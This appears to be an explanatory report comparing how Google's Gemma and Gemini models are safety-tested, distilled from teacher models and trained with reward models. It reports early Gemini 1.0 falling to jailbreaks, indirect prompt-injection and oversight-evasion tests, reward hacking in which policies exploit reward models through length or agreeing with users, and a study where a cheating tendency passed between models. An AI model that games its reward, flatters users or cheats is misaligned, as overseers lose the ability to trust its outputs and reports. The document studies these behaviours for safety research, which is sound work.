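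It is harder to tell why the medical entry is missing. Google DeepMind's model card introduces the five areas with "including", which leaves room for others, but the Gemma Team's technical report uses "specifically", which suggests a complete list. Google may have dropped the rule for Gemma, moved it to another document or simply shortened the list. The omission matters because medical advice was one of two areas the Gemini Team singled out for improvement in its text tests of Gemini 1.0. The Gemma 4 report claims major improvements in every category of content safety, but a reader can't tell whether those categories included medical advice.

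The headings also leave out most of what determines a model's behaviour. A rule against hate speech does not by itself settle whether a model may write a racist character's dialogue for a novelist, and Gemini 2.5's violations were concentrated in cases of that kind. Google has not published the detailed rules for either family. The Gemma reports also lack an equivalent of Gemini's stated goals of helping the user and assuming good intent, which affect how readily a model refuses requests that the lists don't forbid.

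### Filters around Gemini and protection inside Gemma

Because Google runs Gemini on its own servers, it can filter harmful prompts and responses, monitor for abuse, and replace a model after discovering a problem. The Gemini 1.0 report lists safety filters with preset thresholds as the default for cloud customers. AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, lets users turn some of the filters down or off, but Google decides which settings to offer.

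Gemma's built-in protection is in its weights. Training has made certain responses less likely, but anyone who downloads the model can change that with more training. *Gemma* calls the release irreversible and acknowledges that the team could not prevent people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes, although the terms of use prohibited it. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence has no list of forbidden uses. If researchers found a serious flaw in Gemma 4, Google could publish a corrected version, but it could not recall the copies already on other people's computers.

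Developers who build products with Gemma can add their own filters. Google offers a toolkit for this, as well as ShieldGemma 2, a model based on Gemma 3 that labels dangerous, sexually explicit or violent images. Someone who wants harmful output can leave these tools out.

The difference also affects how Google can respond to a bad test result. The Gemini Team passed its findings to the product teams, who could add filters where the model was weak, so Google can accept some weaknesses in a Gemini model that would be harder to justify in a Gemma model. But a Gemma model that refuses too much would put off developers, who can choose from many other open models. Google has not explained how it weighs these pressures, which could lead to different safety tuning even under the same safety policies.

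Google's rules for its most dangerous models assume that it controls access to them. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposed security measures to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, and deployment measures to manage access to dangerous capabilities or prevent the model from displaying them. Once Google has published the weights, protecting them from theft serves no purpose, and Google can no longer control access. For an open model, the main safeguard against a dangerous capability is therefore not to release the model.

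Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the contrast sharper. It introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that it also raised the security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

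### Different amounts of testing

Google's Gemini developers run their own safety tests during training. A separate group then runs assurance evaluations, using prompts the developers do not see, and gives them only general findings. Specialists also attack the model by hand, and outside organisations test some versions.

Red teamers found that early versions of Gemini 1.0 were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and complied with requests promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. The team used the finding to improve later models. For Gemini Advanced, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations.

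The table compares the tests reported for Gemini 2.5 with those for the last two generations of Gemma.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of safety policies | Changes from Gemini 1.5 | "Low", no figure | "Minimal", no figure |
| Unnecessary refusals | Changes in a combined helpfulness score | Not reported | "Low", no figure |
| Automated red teaming | Failure rates | Not reported | Not reported |
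| Indirect prompt injection | Success rates of three attacks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Multiple-choice questions and open questions graded by experts | Multiple-choice questions, no score | Not reported |
| Hacking, AI research and evading oversight | Results on practical tasks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Testing by outside groups | Yes, for an early version of 2.5 Pro | Not reported | Not reported |

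Gemma's first report disclosed more about safety testing. The Gemma Team had people compare Gemma 1.1 with Mistral 7B, a similar open model, on about 400 prompts testing basic safety. The 7B Gemma had a win rate of 63.5%, with ties split evenly between the models. The team also published results on ten public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. Gemma did not lead on all of them. Other researchers could download both models and repeat the tests.

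For Gemma 3, the team used many synthetic hostile queries and had people label the responses, but it published neither the queries nor the violation rate. It also tested the model's knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because the model had improved at science. The biological, radiological and nuclear questions came from an internal dataset, and the chemical questions came from a set developed by outside researchers, which the bibliography lists only as "Personal Communication". The team concluded that Gemma 3's knowledge in these areas was low.

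By the same reasoning, CBRN testing was more important for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3 and Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4. But the Gemma 4 report contains no CBRN results. The team may have run such tests without publishing them, since it wrote that it upheld its commitments under the Frontier Safety Framework.

### Can tests of Gemini stand in for tests of Gemma?

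The Gemma Team tested Gemma 3 lightly, arguing that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about a weaker one. It reserved detailed tests of dangerous capabilities for models that might pose a higher risk. Google applies a similar rule within the Gemini family. Its outside testers examined Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but had not tested the smaller Flash models when the report appeared.

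The argument is reasonable for capabilities, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro can't carry out a certain cyberattack, a much weaker Gemma model probably can't either. The Gemini Team tested 2.5 Pro against critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and it did not reach any of them. Experts found that its answers about biological, radiological and nuclear topics were often accurate and detailed, but that it did not consistently help with the hardest steps.

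The cybersecurity results were less reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the 12 hardest challenges in a new test of hacking skills, and it crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with high-impact attacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its mitigations. Once a Gemini model comes this close to a critical level, its results no longer guarantee that a somewhat weaker open model is safe. Google can restrict Gemini if it reaches that level, but it would need to test Gemma directly before release.

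Fine-tuning weakens the argument further, because someone could train Gemma on specialised material and improve the skill that the Gemini tests found lacking. Test results from larger models can limit what a developer expects of a small one, but they don't show what the small model could do after extra training on a single task.

The argument doesn't apply to refusals or resistance to attack, which depend on each model's own safety training. A test of Gemini can't establish how often Gemma would refuse a dangerous request, and Google's prompt-injection results show that the ranking of two models can change with the method of attack.

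The Gemma Team also gave a reason for considering the release safe that doesn't depend on any similarity to Gemini. It wrote that Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. This is plausible for one small model, but every developer of open models can justify a release by pointing to the others, so the argument offers little protection as open models improve.

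Google has continued to publish dangerous-capability reports for Gemini. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described how it identified scenarios in which the model might give attackers meaningful help towards severe CBRN harm. Its staff used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement. They called their estimates of the harm highly uncertain but useful for deciding which scenarios to examine first. Neither the Gemma 4 report nor its model card contains a comparable analysis.

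### What "the same" evaluations could mean

The Gemma 4 report claims that the model undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The published evidence supports a narrow reading of this claim, in which the basic content tests may be the same for both families. The Gemma Team ran automated and human tests of content safety without filters, under safety policies closely related to Gemini's. The Gemini Team also tested Gemini 1.0 without the filters that users would encounter.

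A broader reading would include prompt injection, outside testing and dangerous capabilities. Google has published results in these areas for Gemini but not for Gemma 4. The Gemma 3 team described its own evaluations as "streamlined", so Gemma 3 did not receive everything that Gemini did. Google may have expanded the programme for Gemma 4, but readers have only the one sentence as evidence.

Outsiders can check part of the claim by downloading Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, giving both the same hostile prompts and seeing whether the newer model breaks the listed safety policies less often. But they can't repeat Google's assurance tests on either family, because Google keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't train models to pass the tests.

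## Distillation from a larger teacher model

The Gemma Team has used larger teacher models to train its models since the second generation, and the Gemini Team does the same for its smaller models. How much of Gemini's behaviour could have reached Gemma through distillation depends on whether the teacher was a Gemini model and how Google used it.

### Three uses of a teacher

Google's reports use "distillation" for more than one procedure, and readers often confuse these procedures with SFT on a teacher's responses. The table distinguishes them by where the text comes from and what the student learns to match.

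| Use of the teacher | Writer of the text | What the student learns to match | Where Google reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training distillation | Mostly people, on the web and elsewhere | The teacher's probabilities for each next token | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), all sizes of Gemma 3 |
| SFT on teacher-written responses | The teacher | The tokens the teacher wrote | Gemma 2 |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each position in the student's text | Gemma 2 and very probably Gemma 3 |

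Best-of-N Distillation (BOND) is absent from the table because, despite its name, it has no larger teacher.

Pre-training distillation mainly passes on knowledge of language and the world. The two post-training uses are more relevant to alignment, because there the student also learns from the teacher how an assistant should answer.

### What a student learns from probabilities

In *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team gives the objective it used for pre-training distillation. At each position in a text, training minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's:

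−Σₓ P_T(x | x_c) · log P_S(x | x_c)

Here x_c is the preceding text, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to x.

Suppose the text so far is "Blot the stain with a clean", and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "cloth" 0.7, "towel" 0.2 and "sponge" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the loss is

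−(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.887

Ordinary pre-training uses only the word that actually came next as the target. If that word was "cloth", the target is a one-hot label, with 1 for "cloth" and 0 for every other word. If the model gave "cloth" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

The distillation loss is higher than the one-hot loss, but the two have different minimums. The one-hot loss reaches zero when the student is certain of "cloth". The distillation loss reaches its minimum when the student matches the teacher exactly. That minimum is about 0.802, the entropy (built-in uncertainty) of the teacher's probabilities, so the student in the example is only 0.085 above it.

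The teacher's probabilities also carry more information than a one-hot label. Training adjusts each word's logit, the raw score behind its probability, in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. The one-hot label raises "cloth" by 0.5 and lowers "towel" and "sponge" by 0.3 and 0.2, even though "towel" is also a plausible word here. The teacher's probabilities raise "cloth" by 0.2 and lower the others by 0.1 each, and the adjustment to "towel" stops once the student gives it a probability of 20%. If the student read many pages whose wording followed the teacher's probabilities, the one-hot adjustments would average out to the same values, but distillation supplies that average at a single position.

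The teacher's predictions take a lot of storage, because each one includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 262,000 for Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes sampling 256 tokens per position according to the teacher's probabilities, setting the rest to zero and rescaling the sampled probabilities to sum to one. This reduces the number of stored values about a thousandfold.

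*Gemini 2.5* describes a very similar shortcut. To save storage, the Gemini Team approximates the teacher's distribution with a "k-sparse" one, which keeps only k tokens. The team did not publish k or how it chooses the tokens, so the two procedures may differ in detail. Even so, this is one of the few places where the Gemma and Gemini reports describe nearly the same technique.

### The published experiments concern pre-training

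The Gemma Team has published several ablations of distillation, meaning experiments that change one part of the training to measure its effect. For Gemma 2, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in two ways. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. By the usual rule for using computing power efficiently, 500 billion tokens was already ten times the optimal number for a model of that size, so the team was looking for improvement from a better training signal instead of more text.

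The benefit of distillation did not shrink as the student grew, at least within a narrow range of sizes. The team used the same 7B teacher for three small models and measured their perplexity, or how poorly they predicted unseen text. Distillation lowered it from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at one billion.

The team also pointed out that the finished Gemma 2 2B averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for Gemma 1 2B, despite training on fewer tokens. This is weaker evidence for distillation because the team had also changed the architecture.

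For Gemma 3, the Gemma Team trained a student model with a small teacher and with a large one, and found that the small teacher worked better in short training runs and the large one in long runs. Earlier researchers had often found that a small student learns more from a smaller teacher. The team suspected that a worse teacher helps at first by acting as a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and that this benefit fades. Gemma's pre-training runs are very long, so the result gave Google a reason to use a large teacher.

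None of these experiments measured distillation in post-training. Gemma 3 27B scored 33 points higher on MATH than Gemma 2 27B, but the team did not separate the effect of the new teacher from that of the new rewards.

The ablations also complicate comparisons between Gemma's pretrained (PT) and instruction-tuned (IT) models. Every Gemma 3 PT model had already learned from a larger model, so comparing it with its IT version can't isolate the full effect of distillation.

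### How on-policy distillation works

For post-training distillation, the Gemma Team cites *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper aims to fix a mismatch between training and use. A student model that trains only on text it didn't write rarely sees the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In use, it may get a subtotal wrong on the second line of a mathematics problem and then have to continue from a line unlike anything in its training data, which leads to more errors.

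Their remedy, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), has the student write the training text:

1. Start with a student that can already write adequate responses, typically after SFT.
2. In a chosen share of the training steps, have the student respond to a batch of prompts. In the remaining steps, take responses from a fixed dataset.
3. Have the teacher compute its next-token probabilities at every position in each response.
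4. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, averaged over the positions.
5. Repeat with the improved student.

If the share in step 2 is 100%, the method is fully on-policy. In the mathematics problem, the teacher would give the wrong subtotal a low probability, and its probabilities on the next line would show the student how to continue after that mistake. The student would learn neither of these things from SFT on the teacher's own solution.

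Step 4 needs a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order in which one compares them:

- **Forward KL:** Σ P_T log(P_T / P_S)
- **Reverse KL:** Σ P_S log(P_S / P_T)

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy above minus the teacher's entropy, which makes it 0.085 in the stain example. The choice has little effect on a student that can match its teacher, but small students often can't. Imagine a teacher that gives two good words 0.49 each and a bad word 0.02, and a student that can manage only one of two approximations:

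| Student | First good word | Second good word | Bad word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out student because it heavily penalises missing anything the teacher considers likely, while reverse KL favours the narrow one because it penalises writing what the teacher considers unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues found that as they moved from forward towards reverse KL, the students' output became less varied but often better, especially when sampling was more random.

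The choice of divergence could also affect safety behaviour. If a teacher answers half of all borderline questions and refuses the other half, a small student trained with reverse KL might refuse nearly all of them, or answer nearly all of them. Its refusal rate would then differ from the teacher's even though it learned only from the teacher. The Gemma Team has not disclosed which divergence it uses.

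Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD with T5, an older family of Google models, using a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy training improved the students about 2.1 times as much as the standard distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. In summarisation, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any human-written summaries, beat conventional distillation on the full dataset, which included those summaries.

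General instruction following was the closest of these tests to Gemma's case. The gains there were smaller, at two percentage points on one set of held-out tasks and one point on another. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL on this test, and the researchers thought it might help the student concentrate on the main intent of an instruction.

The paper also combines distillation with reinforcement learning. RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Here the penalty is for moving away from the teacher, so one training run can both raise the reward and copy the larger model. With a reward for factual consistency, a 250-million-parameter student wrote summaries that were more consistent with the source article than its teacher's. A distilled model can therefore be trained to differ from its teacher in one respect while imitating it in others.

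### What Google has disclosed about distillation

For Gemma 2, the team combined SFT on the teacher's responses with distillation "on the student's distribution", or on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it wrote itself. The team cited Agarwal and colleagues and also MiniLLM, a related method that applies reverse KL to whole responses and trains with reinforcement learning techniques. The team did not report what share of the text was student-written.

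The Gemma 3 report describes "an improved version" of distillation from a "large IT teacher" without explaining the improvement. It cites Agarwal and colleagues, which is the main reason to think the method was still on-policy. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3: The Developer Guide* (Sanseviero and Schmid, 2025) adds that Google distilled a larger instruct model directly into the pre-trained checkpoints. The guide lists distillation and three kinds of reinforcement learning as the four components of post-training, with no separate SFT step. Distillation may have taken over most of SFT's role by then, although the safety chapter of the Gemma 3 report still mentions SFT.

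*Gemma 4 Technical Report* names no distillation method or teacher. It describes the overall approach as similar to Gemma 3's, so distillation probably continued in some form. The core contributors include four of the seven researchers who wrote the GKD paper, but this is only a weak further hint, since people who know a method are also well placed to replace it.

Google was more specific about Gemini 1.5 Flash. Hassabis (2024) wrote in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* that it had been "trained by 1.5 Pro" through distillation. A year later, the Gemini Team reported that its 2.5 models of "Flash size and below" also used distillation, as in the 1.5 series, but did not name the teacher. This account appears in the chapter on architecture and concerns next-token prediction, so it probably describes pre-training. The report's post-training section does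 not mention distillation.

### Is Gemma's teacher a Gemini model?

The Gemma reports leave the teacher unnamed, and the answer may differ between the stages of training.

The simplest reading of *Gemma 2* is that its 27B model, rather than a Gemini model, was the pre-training teacher for its 9B model. The team explained that it chose a 7B teacher for a 2B experiment to keep a ratio similar to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B", so the 9B model's teacher seems to have had 27 billion parameters. That is the size of the largest Gemma 2 model, which the team trained from scratch. The same explanation can't cover all of Gemma 3, because the team also distilled its 27B model, presumably from a larger one.

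Model sizes suggest that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 had Gemini teachers in post-training. Google described the post-training teachers of both as larger models. No released Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 model was larger than 27B, so the 27B models must have had a teacher from outside the released Gemma family. Google's large instruction-tuned models at the time were mostly Gemini models.

The tokenizers also suggest that the teacher was a Gemini model. Gemma uses Gemini's tokenizers, and comparing probabilities token by token is simple only when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. A Gemini model would therefore have been a very convenient teacher, although using Gemini's tokenizers has other advantages, such as better handling of many languages.

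A Gemini model is thus the most likely post-training teacher for the 27B models, though Google could have trained a large model just for this purpose. The teacher could also have been a version of Gemini fine-tuned differently from the one customers use. In that case, Gemma would have learned from a model that nobody outside Google has tested, and how closely Gemma resembles the public Gemini would be less predictable.

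### Why Gemma is closer to Flash than to Pro

Based on Google's disclosures, Gemma is closer to Gemini Flash than to the largest Gemini models. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each learned from a larger model, using similarly shortened lists of that model's next-token probabilities. Google has disclosed no larger teacher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its description of the distilled models as "Flash size and below" implies that Pro had none.

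The difference affects what researchers can infer about each model. If Gemma and Flash both tend to answer confidently when the evidence is thin, they may have learned this from a teacher, or they may lack the capacity to reproduce the teacher's finer distinctions. Pro's behavior must come mainly from its own data and rewards. Studying how a model becomes less cautious than its teacher during distillation could therefore help explain Flash's behavior, but very little of Pro's.

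If Pro taught both Flash and Gemma, each would be one distillation step from Pro. If Pro taught Flash and Flash then taught Gemma, Gemma would be two steps from Pro, and each step could have introduced errors.

Gemma and Gemini Flash are similar in method but not in performance. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.1, far closer to Gemini 2.0 Pro's 64.7 than to Gemma 3 27B's 42.4. The similarity in method may also be incomplete, because Google has not reported on-policy distillation in Flash's post-training, the stage most relevant to alignment.

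### Which traits a student inherits

A student model predictably picks up its teacher's visible habits, such as frequent bulleted lists. The teacher's influence is strongest on prompts like those in the training set. If Google used few prompts that involve long tasks with tools, for example, Gemma would learn little about how its teacher behaves in such tasks.

Research on subliminal learning raises the possibility that students also acquire traits with no visible connection to the training text. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025. In their experiment, as recounted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), they instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked about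 its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

At first the effect seemed to require that teacher and student start as the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model and offered a mathematical argument based on shared initial weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's numbers and also concluded that nothing transferred. The largest rise was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2% of answers, while one preference for tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. If these results applied to Google's models, Gemma wouldn't inherit hidden traits from its teacher, because a small model can't share its initial weights with a much larger one.

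The experiment closest to Gemma's situation had a different result. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used on-policy distillation. They gave teachers a preference for bears, had students continue ordinary text, removed any text that mentioned bears, and trained the students on the teachers' probabilities. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some of which differed in size or family. Sharing a starting point did not consistently help the preference transfer.

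When Tang and colleagues instead trained students on number sequences, preferences transferred between different models, but usually weakly. With the same model as teacher and student, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the typical gain among those students was 35 percentage points. With models of two different sizes, the figures were 18% and about 2 points. On-policy distillation, the method Google reports for Gemma, therefore seems to pass traits between different models more reliably than training on teacher-generated text.

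The transfer happens largely through the teacher's next-word probabilities. Even when a text never mentions bears, the teacher may give "bear" an unusually high probability as the next word, and the student learns from that probability. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost vanished from a smaller model to a larger one.

The same mechanism could bypass the Gemma Team's filter for "mistaken self-identification". A Gemini teacher would presumably give "Gemini" a high probability after the words "My name is", even if the name appeared nowhere in the text. Gemma 3 introduces itself correctly, so if its teacher was a Gemini model, the team must have dealt with the problem, perhaps by leaving out such prompts or through later training. It would not have made such a correction for preferences that no one thought to check.

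These results may not all apply to Gemma. Tang and colleagues mostly used small pretrained models and simple preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their smallest model, with 160 million parameters, passed its preference to larger models but picked up little from them, and Gemma also learns from a larger model. The strength of a teacher's preference did not fully predict how much it passed on, since teachers that had learned their preference from first-person statements held it more strongly but transmitted it less. A researcher could therefore measure a trait in Gemini accurately and still misjudge how much of it Gemma would inherit.

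Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They reproduced it in Gemma 3 4B, with copies of the same model as teacher and student, but found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues dispute part of this because they observed transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. Google has not described its post-training as using LoRA, so this disagreement bears directly on whether Gemma could be affected.

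Other work suggests that a teacher can pass on more than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters accurately, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% with a different LoRA setting. The researchers also transferred a tendency to cheat at a chess game. Several of the effects were stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. All the successful transfers were between copies of the same model, and a student from another family gained nothing. The researchers noted that commercial training data may overlap with the trait in question, which could strengthen transfer, but they did not test this.

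A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait alone would miss. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that became more likely to show such a trait. A researcher who found no exact copy of a Gemini quirk in Gemma therefore could not rule out that the teacher had influenced the model.

For Gemma, the visible route is probably more important. The teacher graded or wrote answers to real requests, so its tone and its standards for refusals could pass to Gemma without hidden signals. How much of this remains in the released model depends on the reinforcement learning that accompanied distillation. Rewards that favoured the teacher's behaviour would have reinforced what Gemma copied, while rewards for shorter answers or fewer refusals would have trained some of it away.

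## Reward models and other training rewards

Unlike distillation, reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the policy writes, so the policy's behaviour depends heavily on where the scores come from. The first Gemma and Gemini reports describe scores from a model of human preferences. By 2025, both teams also used rewards from programs that check answers.

### From raters' choices to a score

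The Gemma Team used the Bradley–Terry formula for the first Gemma models. Under this formula, a gap of 1 between two responses' scores means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

Training minimises −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 when the rater chose the other. Each choice moves the scores in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the choices that the reward model considered least likely change it most. This helps when the rater noticed something the scores did not reflect, but it also gives a careless mistake on this pair almost three times the influence of a correct choice.

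*Gemma* says the team trained this reward function "similarly to Gemini", but this is hard to check because *Gemini* doesn't name Bradley–Terry when it describes reward modelling. The Gemini Team also collected feedback on individual responses, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't use directly because it needs pairs, so "similarly" may refer only to the general approach. Using Bradley–Terry for both families wouldn't suggest that they shared ratings or reward models, because it is a standard choice for RLHF.

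The Gemini Team found that the value of its ratings depended greatly on which prompts it selected and how it sampled the candidate responses. It did not explain why, but a rater has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers, and comparing a good answer with gibberish gives the reward model no new information. The ratings covered creativity, safety, factual accuracy and other qualities, in proportions that the team did not publish.

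The team also measured how much RLHF added to SFT. Raters compared two versions of Gemini Pro for the Apps on image tasks, one trained with SFT and RLHF and one with SFT alone. Each choice was scored from −1.5 to 1.5, with positive scores meaning that the rater preferred the RLHF version. The average was +0.223, with a margin of 0.06. On the same scale, moving from Pro to the larger Ultra improved coding answers by 0.13. This comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but it suggests that RLHF can improve answers as much as using a bigger model. The Gemma Team published no such figure and reported only that both SFT and RLHF were important for Gemma 1's results.

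### How a policy exploits its reward model

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, trace reward hacking to two weaknesses in reward models.

One problem is distribution shift. As the policy changes, its responses look less like the ones people rated. The reward model's scores then become less reliable and often more extreme, and an undeserved high score pushes the policy further in the same direction. Gemini 1.0 addresses this directly by repeatedly updating the reward model, but that requires a steady supply of new ratings.

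The other weakness is that raters are inconsistent. In InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that used RLHF, raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Tired or confused raters may choose the longer, politer or more heavily bulleted answer instead of the better one, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn to score bullet points highly whatever they contain.

A policy that hacks its reward might write ungrammatical or needlessly long text, or agree with whatever the user believes. Reward hacking also makes it harder to choose which version of a policy to release, because the reward can keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

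For Gemma 1, the automatic rater, a larger model that compared the policy's answers with a baseline's, provided a check on the reward model. If the reward rises while the rater picks the policy's answers less often, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, and developers can change the training settings, for example by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The check is useful because the policy does not train on the rater's verdicts. It would fail if the rater and the reward model had the same flaw. If both favoured long answers, for example, the policy could raise both its reward and its win rate by writing longer ones.

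### Gemma 2's much larger reward model

*Gemma 2* describes a new reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". The team kept a similar RLHF algorithm, so the reward model was the main change at this stage. The new reward model was also geared more towards conversation, especially over several turns. For example, if a user mentions that a stained shirt is silk and asks two messages later how to wash it, advice to use a hot cycle might look fine on its own, but a reward model that considers the whole conversation should score it low.

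The reward model's size also suggests what it was built from. Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. A reward model ten times the size of Gemma 2 27B would have about 270 billion parameters, far more than any released Gemma model. If the tenfold ratio applied to the 27B policy, Google probably started from a Gemini model or a large model it never released. If it applied only to the smaller policies, a 27B reward model would have been large enough for the 2B one.

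A reward model built from Gemini could bring some of Gemini's tendencies into Gemma, in addition to any influence from the teacher. But the raters' choices would also shape the reward model, and for Gemma 2 those choices still covered only English.

### Averaging several reward models into one

The team behind *Gemma 3 Technical Report* used Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM), trained on human feedback. Ramé and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, had published the method in January 2024. It has three steps:

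1. Take a language model after SFT and add a final layer that outputs a score.
2. Train several copies on the same preference data, changing the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, so that each copy turns out slightly different.
3. Average the copies' weights, number by number, to obtain a single reward model.

The researchers could make the copies more varied by starting them from different points in the SFT run. They called this variant Baklava because its diagram is diamond-shaped.

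WARM can average the copies' weights because the copies share their pre-training. Averaging two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one, because they can store the same knowledge in different places. In the researchers' tests, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the copies were on average.

The older approach is an ensemble, which keeps all the reward models and averages their scores. To run, an ensemble of six needs six times the memory and computing power of a single reward model, while WARM needs no more than a single model. The two methods also treat rare features differently.

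To reward a feature of a text, a reward model has to detect the feature and give it weight in the score. Imagine that a few mislabelled examples have taught one copy to reward exclamation marks, while a second copy ignores them. Both numbers, detection and weight, are 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second:

- **Averaging the scores** gives exclamation marks a strength of (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) / 2 = 0.5.
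- **Averaging the weights** sets detection to 0.5 and weight to 0.5, so the strength is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A feature that both copies learned, such as factual accuracy, has a strength of 1 in both an ensemble and WARM. With many copies, a feature learned by a fraction p of them has strength p in an ensemble and p² in WARM. If 90% of the copies learned a feature, WARM keeps it at 0.81, but if only 20% did, WARM reduces it to 0.04. Ramé and colleagues derived this result for a two-layer model with independent features, and they expected the effect to be stronger in deeper networks. The features of real reward models aren't independent.

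The squared term would explain why WARM resists noisy labels. Copies tend to memorise mistaken labels in different ways, but most learn the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones. The researchers tested this by swapping 25% of the training labels and comparing WARM with an ensemble. WARM reproduced far fewer of the wrong labels. It did slightly worse on the correct labels in the training data, but was more accurate on summaries from models that had not supplied training examples. These results are consistent with WARM memorising less and generalising better.

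### The summarisation experiment

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summarization, using small versions of PaLM, a Google language model that preceded Gemini. A large PaLM model chose the better summary in each pair, and the reward models learned from its choices. The same large model later judged the results.

| What WARM was used for | Compared with | WARM's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several candidate summaries | A random candidate | Up to 92.5% |
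| Training a policy, with six reward models averaged | The policy before reinforcement learning | 99.8% |
| Training a policy, with six reward models averaged | A policy trained with the best single reward model | 79.4% |

The last comparison is the most informative, because almost any working reward model should improve on a policy that has had no reinforcement learning.

The researchers checked for reward hacking by scoring the policies with a separate, larger reward model that had different pre-training. This control score rose during training and then collapsed. It peaked higher and fell later with WARM than with a single reward model or an ensemble of two. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. WARM also worked best with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting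 model, since the policy could change more before WARM's scores became unreliable.

Averaging two reward models improved accuracy on new summaries by less than one percentage point, but the gains in training were much larger. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore seems a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands a policy that is learning to exploit it.

WARM doesn't remove a bias that every copy has learned. If all the reward models score summaries mainly by length, the averaged model will too. The copies must also share an architecture and pre-training, whereas an ensemble can combine unrelated models and use their disagreement as a warning. In the experiment, PaLM both labelled the training data and judged the final summaries, so the win rates measure how well the policies matched PaLM's judgments rather than how much people liked the results.

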